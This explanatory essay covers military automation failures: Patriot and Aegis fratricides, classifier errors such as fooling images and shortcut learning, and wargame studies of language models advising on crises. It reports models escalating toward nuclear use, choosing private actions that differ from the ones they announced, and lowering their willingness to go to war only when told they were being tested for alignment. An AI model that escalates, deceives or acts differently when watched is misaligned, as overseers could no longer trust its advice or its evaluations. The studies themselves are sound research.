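Two checks should have prevented this. The first was IFF, which should have identified the Tornado as friendly. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that IFF had performed very poorly during the war. The second was the crew, but the Army had taught them to trust the system. Hawley regards their acceptance of the classification as the predictable result of that training. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's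 output without checking it enough.

A computer that sorts objects by how they move can misclassify an aircraft that happens to move like a missile, even when every part is working. Better training might have led the crew to question the result, but they would have had very little time, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery while they were checking.

### The F/A-18

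After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before another battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A battery could then process a target automatically, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On April 2 a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes this false track to electromagnetic interference but does not say what caused the interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

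The type of Patriot missile used switches on its own seeker near the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile there, so the seeker locked on to an F/A-18 that happened to be nearby, and the impact killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft.

Scharre argues that controlling an autonomous system requires being able to predict what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong. Commanders had added the standby setting to make correction easier, but it made prediction harder. A routine order to get ready had become an order to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand, saying the director had enough information to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews in both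 accidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

The main contributing factors in the three shootdowns were of different kinds:

| Aircraft | Contributing factor | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | The IFF gate did not follow the selected aircraft | Design assumption |
| Flight 655 | The large screens did not show altitude | Design assumption |
| Flight 655 | Crew members reported a descent, and nobody checked | Human action |
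| Tornado | The computer classified a jet as an anti-radiation missile | Design assumption |
| Tornado | IFF did not identify the jet as friendly | Malfunction or design assumption |
| Tornado | The crew accepted the classification | Human action |
| F/A-18 | Interference produced a false missile track | Malfunction or design assumption |
| F/A-18 | In automatic mode, a ready launcher could fire without a further order | Design assumption |
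| F/A-18 | The director ordered the launchers to ready | Human action |

As at Dhahran, the two uncertain entries depend on what the specifications required. Whatever they required, the false track led to the F/A-18's destruction only because the battery was also in automatic mode with a launcher ready.

### How rare were the errors?

By Hawley's count, Patriot batteries engaged 11 targets during the war, and two of those engagements were fratricides. That is 18 percent, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a fratricide, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 percent.

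The percentage also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If there had been 90 engagements that were not fratricides instead of nine, the same two fratricides would have been 2 in 92, or about 2 percent, but the batteries would have been just as dangerous to friendly aircraft.

The losses are better compared with the number of times a friendly aircraft could have been shot down by mistake. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. Many flights must have passed more than one battery. If the average was five, there would have been 205,000 encounters between a friendly aircraft and a battery, with one fatal error in every 102,500. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 encounters would have had only about a 9 percent chance of producing even one fatal error.

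This calculation unrealistically treats every encounter as equally risky. The false track that led to the F/A-18's loss did not begin with an aircraft, so radar operating hours might be a better measure of that danger. Even so, a classification rule that is almost always right can produce several false targets if it runs often enough, and when real targets are rare, false ones can make up a large share of those that crews see.

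Base rates matter for the Vincennes too. Airlines made more than 1,000 flights a week in the Persian Gulf, so there had probably been more than 20,000 since Iran's last confirmed air attack on a ship, on February 2, five months earlier. An unidentified aircraft over the Gulf was therefore very likely to be civilian. Rogers had reasons to think that this one was different. It flew towards the ship during a battle, did not answer, and came from an airport with military aircraft, where Iranian fighters had taken off during fighting in April. These reasons made an attack more likely than usual, but airliners also used that airport and sometimes failed to answer, so the evidence was weaker than it must have seemed at the time.

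### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units during operations, reacted to the second fratricide by forbidding them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but crews often have too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. The batteries did not fire again, and fortunately no more ballistic missiles came.

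The Army made longer-lasting changes as well. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and used cases like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. As of 2017, however, Hawley thought the Army had not gone far enough. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

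Hawley does not rule out operating Patriot automatically. People could not approve every step fast enough to keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks the mistake was to adopt Safeguard's way of fighting without considering how different Patriot's surroundings were. Running the same software in automatic mode might be reasonable against a salvo but reckless under a busy route for friendly aircraft.

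### Has it happened again?

On December 22, 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The first jet was hit after its crew ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

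This case involved more broken equipment than the Vincennes shootdown did. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the voyage and was not working properly that night, which the sailors on watch did not know. The ship had also repeatedly lost Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. It had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems of its own. The Navy found that some of the software faults affecting IFF existed across the fleet, and spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

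People added to the confusion. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and had marked the two jets as "unknown". Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A missing friendly reply is a warning if IFF works and almost meaningless if it is broken, but an operator who does not know about the fault will still read it as a warning. After a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

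The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is narrower. It lists too little joint training, too little challenge from colleagues on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group of ships. The training problem was real, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. But the summary does not mention equipment, even though the main means of recognising the jets was faulty. The investigation also held the captain responsible. It called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised crew members for relying too much on information from the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025).

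Telling crews to check the particular fact a decision depends on would be more useful than telling them to trust their computers less. On the Vincennes, that would have meant reading the altitude twice. On the Gettysburg, it would have meant first finding out whether IFF was working. Trusting the computers less might have helped the Gettysburg's crew and the Patriot crews, but it would not prevent all these accidents, because the Vincennes crew was wrong about an altitude that its computers had right.

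Friendly fire does not always involve an automated system. On March 2, 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. US Central Command at first attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a missile battery. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the matter believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. If they were right, a pilot made the mistake.

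## How do machines recognise things differently from people?

Unlike the Aegis and Patriot computers, many newer systems learn to recognise objects from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. They can be more accurate than people overall and still fail on images that a person would find easy, sometimes while reporting near-certainty.

### From pixels to a stated confidence

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so an image 256 pixels wide and 256 high is a list of 196,608 numbers. An image classifier, a program that assigns images to a fixed set of classes, passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, usually replaces negative totals with zero, and passes the new numbers on. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to parts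 such as wheels or ears. The last layer produces one score for each class. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class usually gets the highest score.

A formula called softmax then turns the scores into confidences:

confidence in a class = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all classes

The results are always positive and always add up to 100 percent. Imagine a classifier with only three classes, in which the score for "baseball" depends mainly on how much red stitching on white the image contains:

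| Input | Baseball score | Starfish score | Remote control score | Confidence in "baseball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a baseball | 6 | 1 | 1 | 98.7% |
| Wallpaper covered in red stitching | 12 | 1 | 1 | 99.997% |
| Random static | −10 | −20 | −20 | 99.99% |

The wallpaper has no ball in it, but it gets a higher confidence than the photograph because it has more stitching. The static fits all three classes badly, though it fits "baseball" slightly less badly than the others. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 1,000 from every score would leave the confidences unchanged. A confidence near 100 percent therefore means only that one class scored well above the others on the list, and the image may not resemble anything in the training data.

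### The fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known early demonstration that this happens in real classifiers. The researchers used AlexNet, a network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs. Their program started with random images, altered them one at a time, and kept any alteration that made the network more confident in a class than any earlier image had. In one version, the program changed individual pixels, which produced static. In another, it changed a formula that drew the whole picture, which produced waves, stripes and repeated shapes. The network labelled examples of both kinds as familiar objects with at least 99.6 percent confidence.

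Fooling the network with static was much harder than with regular patterns. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence in the static across the 1,000 classes was only about 22 percent, and it reached 99 percent in just 45 classes. The regular patterns reached a median of 88 percent after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence in real photographs. A smaller network that read handwritten digits was even easier to fool. Within 50 rounds, it was 99.99 percent confident that images that looked nothing like digits were digits.

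The patterns usually contained some features of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" had orange on blue, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it, as in the wallpaper example. They concluded that the network had learned parts of objects rather than their overall structure. A dozen pairs of fox ears did not lower its confidence, though a real photograph hardly ever shows that many.

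Nguyen and colleagues tried to make the digit network harder to fool by adding a class for fooling images and retraining it. The network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but a new search still found others, even after they had repeated the process many times.

These images came from a deliberate search, and people are unlikely to come across one by chance. AlexNet was also a weak classifier by today's standards. Its first answer was wrong for about 43 percent of ordinary test photographs. The experiment showed that a classifier can be highly confident it has recognised an object that isn't there, but not how often this happens in normal use.

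Scharre argues that an autonomous system may well perform better than a person under normal conditions, but in unexpected ones it may make mistakes that a person would not. The difficulty of predicting these mistakes is then a greater danger than their number, because operators would never make them themselves. A soldier knows without instruction that fog hides vehicles and will probably distrust a detector in fog, but hardly anyone would think to distrust it because of a striped awning.

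### Shortcuts, unfamiliar data and missing context

Training rewards a classifier for correct answers, however it reaches them. If most photographs of boats include water, the classifier can do well by responding partly to the water. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right.

Researchers can detect shortcuts by combining the outline of one object with the surface texture of another and seeing which object the classifier names. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report that when people name one of the two objects, they choose the outline 96 percent of the time. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large classifier that anyone can download, chose it 60 percent of the time. When the researchers blurred the images, which removes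 fine texture, the classifier's figure rose to 96 percent without retraining. The classifier could evidently use shape, but often followed texture when it was available.

Shortcuts can be useful. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that the best models were better than people at recognising some badly distorted images. The researchers think it very likely that the models used the background as well as the object. This helps as long as objects appear against their usual backgrounds.

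A distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use no longer resemble its training data, as when a detector trained in daylight has to work at night. In the simplest kind, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not, so a tank in snow should still be labelled a tank. Whether an image is unfamiliar to a model depends on its training data, so people can't tell by looking at the image. For years researchers tested classifiers on images with blur and visual noise. Li and colleagues point out that such images are now common in training data collected from the web, so a model may do well on them only because it was trained on similar ones.

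They therefore invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with pasted image patches. Choosing among 16 classes, one large model recognised 99.8 percent of the undistorted pictures but only 45 percent of the mosaics and 25 percent of the pictures with patches. After further training on pictures distorted in the same ways, those figures rose to 81 and 67 percent. The distorted pictures had contained enough information for this, but the original model had not learned to use it.

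The American military encountered a distribution shift in Ukraine. Maven, a Pentagon project that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, had been trained on images gathered during the war in Afghanistan. According to ARI, an American policy group, Maven was of little use for monitoring refugees after Russia's invasion until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI describes this as the algorithm working exactly as designed on inputs it was not designed for. ARI also says that such failures come without warning, but people noticed this one, probably because the results were poor overall. They would have more trouble noticing a system that was wrong only about one unusual type of vehicle.

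A classifier also lacks context. It receives only pixels, whereas a guard knows where the camera is, what happened a minute ago and who might have a reason to be there. Scharre attributes many failures of automation to machines' inability to depart from instructions and use common sense.

That criticism has become less true of models that combine images with language. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them film scenes of complicated social behaviour. One scene showed a nurse giving a boy an injection. The 2017 model described it as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", but a 2024 model described the injection and the boy's energetic reaction to it. The five newest models wrote descriptions about as accurate as the best human ones, and nearly all the types of error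 the researchers looked for had disappeared. The one that remained was that models sometimes relied on different parts of a scene than people did, which the researchers found by covering about a third of each image at a time.

### Marines in a cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how eight US Marines got past a detector by moving in ways it had not learned. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that the detector was part of Squad X, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research. DARPA's team had spent six days improving the system with a group of Marines. Business Insider reported that, for a final test, the Marines put the robot carrying the detector in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch the robot without being detected.

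Developers had trained a DARPA robot's algorithm to detect people walking, and it failed to detect Marines who didn't look like people walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes Scharre's informant, who could hear the two in the box giggling all the way and see the one dressed as a tree smiling.

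This is one participant's anecdote, and the published accounts do not give the detector's success rate against people who walked normally. The Marines were also trying to beat it. But the detector could have missed them without malfunctioning. A human sentry would have been suspicious of a giggling box that crossed a road, even without having seen one before, because the sentry would know that boxes do not move by themselves.

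### How far do machines and people make the same mistakes?

Accuracy alone cannot answer this, since two observers can each get 80 of 100 images right and fail on completely different ones. Researchers therefore measure error consistency, written κ (kappa), which asks how often two observers are both right or both wrong, compared with chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

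If a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so they will agree on about 68. If they share 12 of their 20 mistakes, they are both right on 72 and agree on 84. The statistic κ measures how far their agreement exceeds the level expected from unrelated mistakes, and here it is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. It would be 1 if they shared all their mistakes. Two people do not reach 1 either, so a model's agreement with people should be compared with the agreement between people.

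Three studies from 2026 allow that comparison. Wolff and colleagues used an existing set of answers from people who saw each distorted picture for a fifth of a second. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 filled-in silhouettes that ten people had already tried to identify. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 960 questions about pictures to 20 models and 153 people, though not every person answered every question.

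| Study | Agreement between people (κ) | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Wolff and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.26 to 0.31 for the best earlier models, 0.37 for one model after blurring |
| Athreya and Malladi | Average over pairs of the ten people | 34 models were more accurate than people. Of these, 4 matched the human level of agreement, and the median of the other 30 was 78% of it |
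| Kang and colleagues | 0.63 | About 0.4 at best |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Kang and colleagues compared each person with the majority of the others rather than with one other person. But most models in all three studies share fewer mistakes with people than people share with each other. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* after sorting distorted images by how hard people found them. Models that had learned from both images and text were most consistently the closest to people, but none approached the human level. Many of the models they tested were old.

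Machines have caught up with people in accuracy on many recognition tasks, but their errors have not become more like people's. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people on their six distortions, and the best models matched or beat the best person. Agreement between models and people on errors did not rise with accuracy. It ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as a 2021 study of older models had found.

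The best evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from the four models that matched the human level of agreement on silhouettes, led by Claude Opus 4.6. They were more accurate than people and also tended to fail on the same images. This is a real change, but it rests on only 80 images. Several other closed models (those whose makers do not release them for download) were as accurate as the four but fell short of the human level of agreement. Blurring raised OpenCLIP's agreement with people from 0.28 to 0.37 but lowered its accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, which is also the human average on that test.

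Wolff and colleagues think such a trade-off is unavoidable, because a model can only become much more accurate than people by using information that people do not use. Part of the trade-off is arithmetic. Suppose people get 20 of 100 images wrong and a model gets only 2 wrong, both among those 20. κ is then only 0.15, even though the model makes no mistakes that people do not make. A low κ for a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its mistakes are strange. Counting the images that nearly everyone gets right and the model gets wrong would be more useful.

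On some visual tasks, models still make many mistakes that people don't. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual problems of 17 kinds. Three people averaged 96 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, solved nine problems and none at all in 11 of the 17 kinds. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people were right 79 to 87 percent of the time, depending on how crowded the scene was, and no model reached 40 percent.

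Claims that a model sees better than people also need care, because human scores depend on the test conditions. In Kang and colleagues' study, 13 of the 20 models beat people who glimpsed each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 101 reports introducing such tests, 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit.

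### Don't people make strange mistakes too?

People also make mistakes, as the Vincennes crew did when they reported that a climbing airliner was descending. It may therefore seem unfair to hold odd mistakes against machines.

Scharre replies that people's mistakes vary. Different people in the same situation may reach very different conclusions, so thousands of them across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. By contrast, every copy of an ordinary classifier gives the same answer to the same image.

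Suppose 100 guard posts all see the same unusual object, and both people and models misidentify objects of this kind 10 percent of the time. If one person at each post judges independently, about 10 will be wrong, and the chance that more than 20 are wrong is less than 1 in 1,000. If each post instead uses a copy of the same model, and every copy receives the same image, there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 are wrong and a 90 percent chance that none are. Both groups average 10 mistakes, but only the copies are at serious risk of a mass failure.

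Language models choose their words with some randomness, but this reduces this risk only partly. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models three times each on images in which they had to follow a path and list eight colours in order. Agreement between runs of the same model on which images it got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave identical wrong lists 42 to 74 percent of the time, although a great many wrong lists were possible.

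People's mistakes are less independent than the guard-post example implies. Xu and colleagues found that mild distortions often create a "false lead" that draws several people to the same wrong answer. In Kang and colleagues' study, every model correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. For the stronger models, about three-quarters of these questions came from three sets, some of which involve small details in large pictures. Training can also give people the same bad habit, as when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust their computers.

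A weaker form of Scharre's argument still holds. People share many mistakes, but often for reasons that other people understand, such as a target being too small to make out, and commanders can allow for those mistakes. Copies of a model share nearly all their mistakes, including ones that nobody expects. But copies in different places receive different images, so a flaw that appears only from one angle may not affect all of them at once.

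A second copy of a model is therefore a poor check on the first, much as Ariane 5's backup computer was no help to the main one. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested this with models that had to click on items on a computer screen. A second run of the same model repeated 64 to 83 percent of the first run's wrong clicks. In one comparison, checking for disagreement between two runs of GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, while checking for disagreement with a different model caught 14. But even different models can share a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool one network, and some of the images also got 99.99 percent confidence from a second network with a different design.

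## How do machines decide differently from people in a crisis?

A machine can recognise everything in a situation correctly and still choose differently from a person who knows the same facts. Most of the evidence comes from wargames, exercises in which players act as commanders or governments in an invented conflict. Since 2024 researchers have given some of these roles to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. The practical worry is about the advice such models could give to decision-makers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those people.

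### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

RAND, an American research institute, studied the problem before language models could play such games. Its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) drew on a wargame in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give these systems and used that choice to show resolve. The systems' speed also led to unintended escalation.

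Deterrence, or dissuading an opponent from acting, depends on each side reading the other's behaviour. Switching a weapon to automatic can signal resolve because it leaves less room for hesitation, but it also makes it harder to respond if the opponent backs down. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

Suppose a ship's software fires at any armed boat that comes within five miles. A boat at 4.9 miles slows down to show that its crew wants to talk. A human captain might understand, but the software measures only distance, so it fires, and the boat's government may conclude that somebody decided to start a war. If the boat had stopped at 5.1 miles, the same government might have thought the ship was deliberately holding its fire and sent more boats closer. In both cases, the government would mistake the result of a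 rule it cannot see for an intentional signal. When both sides use autonomous systems, people have to interpret what machines do, and the machines have to interpret the actions of both people and other machines.

RAND called the report exploratory. The game showed that speed can cause unintended escalation, but one game cannot show how often this would happen. It also tested how people use machines, so it provides little evidence of what a machine would advise a president to do.

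### Five language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, run invented nations that could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. The nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

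*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes simulations in which AI models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models chose some. The simulations had no human players for comparison, so they could not show whether people would have been more careful.

### Language models against national security experts

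*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of national security experts and language models in a fictional crisis. The study began with 107 experts and grew to 214, in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in 2026, as a US carrier group faced many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, they recommended a response and decided how far to let the Navy use a new AI weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and planned what to do next. The researchers gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and asked each to simulate whole teams of experts discussing and choosing.

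| Players | Actions chosen about as often as the experts chose them (of 21) | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

"About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, if half the teams chose an action, the simulated rate would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to be significant, so the table probably overstates the agreement. The 65 percent is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 78 percent.

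The models were more warlike than the experts in only some of their choices. In the first move, all three favored holding fire unless fired upon more strongly than the experts did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats. It became even more likely to fire when the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation. This may have been consistent with those priorities, because avoiding escalation was listed third, after protecting American lives and limiting damage to the ships.

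The simulated discussions differed from real ones more than the decisions did. The simulated experts made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when Lamparth and colleagues told the models to make them disagree. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. Anyone using these models to predict how a particular group would behave would therefore have got much the same prediction for any group.

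### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had more capable models play a longer game. He ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one for each model against a copy of itself. The models led two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then privately chose its actual action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

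At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the opponent's homeland. The models reached all-out nuclear war only three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that the game's accident rule raised to the maximum.

In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions available. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which happened 45 times. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its own level of force only 25 percent of the time.

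GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it was usually restrained, used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time, and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline it always used them, and it won 75 percent. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. But only certain crises had deadlines, so something else about those crises may have contributed to the difference.

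The accident rule also produced the kind of misreading that an opponent's autonomous ship could cause. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. On the final turn of one game, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The rule turned them into all-out nuclear war, and Gemini, playing the other side, could see only the result.

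Another rule rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they had a chance to learn this. Their refusal to concede may reflect the scoring as much as the models themselves.

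### What the games can and cannot show

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, wargaming specialists Panda and Reddie (2026) object to how commentators used these results. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between models provides evidence about models but hardly any about how a crisis between human leaders would unfold. That is a good reason not to replace human players with software. The concern about models as advisers remains, because a government would need to know its adviser's tendencies.

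In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a different game, a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may matter more than the models' disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell which of their changes from Payne's design made the difference.

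Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested models without a war game. They wrote 76 crises and asked eight models what a nuclear-armed state should do, with five possible answers: no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Using nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of each model's recommendations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. The models recommended threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

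| Experiment | Format | What there was to win | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Many turns, menu of actions | Territory, which went to the side that escalated more | 20 of 21 games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Several turns, free choice of action | Nothing, unless the players set a goal | None, apart from demonstrations |
| League and Dawson, third version | Several turns, free choice of action | One side had to settle the dispute on its terms | Yes |
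| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five answers | Nothing | Under 2% of answers |

Some of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent comes from counting games in one case and answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which makes about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one use:

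1 − 0.98^31 = 0.47

In a real crisis, one side's attack makes the other's more likely, so decisions are not independent. Even so, the calculation shows that a tendency that seems negligible in a single answer could matter greatly over a long crisis. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the rules, the models and the pressure each game put on them.

These three studies show what models did under particular rules and how much the rules matter. None of them included human players facing the same choices, so they do not show that people would have done better.

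### How wording changes the decision

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's choice even when the facts of the crisis stay the same. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each scenario gave high or low forecasts for the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Half the trials included an extra sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models.

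The extra sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 models with it. The shift came from a drop in the influence of success and of support at home. On average, the influence of civilian victims hardly changed once Chupilkin allowed for the lower scores.

The language a model reasons in can matter even more. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised an invented country on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, and a nuclear strike always won. In the version where the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese.

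Touchent then added an instruction about which language to reason in:

| Language of the prompt | Language of the reasoning | Runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

Just telling the model to write out its analysis in English had raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. Each figure in the table comes from only 30 runs, so the fall from 93 to 80 percent when only the language of the prompt changed could be chance, but the fall from 93 to 37 percent when only the language of the reasoning changed is too large to be chance. Not every model showed this language effect. Five of the nine launched most of the time whatever the language, and four of those five almost always did.

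Framing can also push models towards force. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used eight models to simulate a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty. When the researchers framed the scenario around coercion, the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent. The study measured only how the models responded to the framing, although the paper takes the result as evidence of how models represent power and authority.

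A model can recommend different actions when asked about the same crisis more than once. Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to each model five times, changing only the order of the answer options, and all five recommendations agreed for just 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended nuclear force or a nuclear threat in some runs and neither in others.

### Why do models escalate?

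"It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, told Politico, as quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. She added that nobody really knows why. The effects of wording are the best-established part of the answer, because researchers changed the wording and measured what happened, while the other explanations are mostly conjecture.

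Models learn from what people have written. Panda and Reddie argue that writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with relatively little on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on opponents believing they would use them. Officials' private doubts are less likely to appear in the training data.

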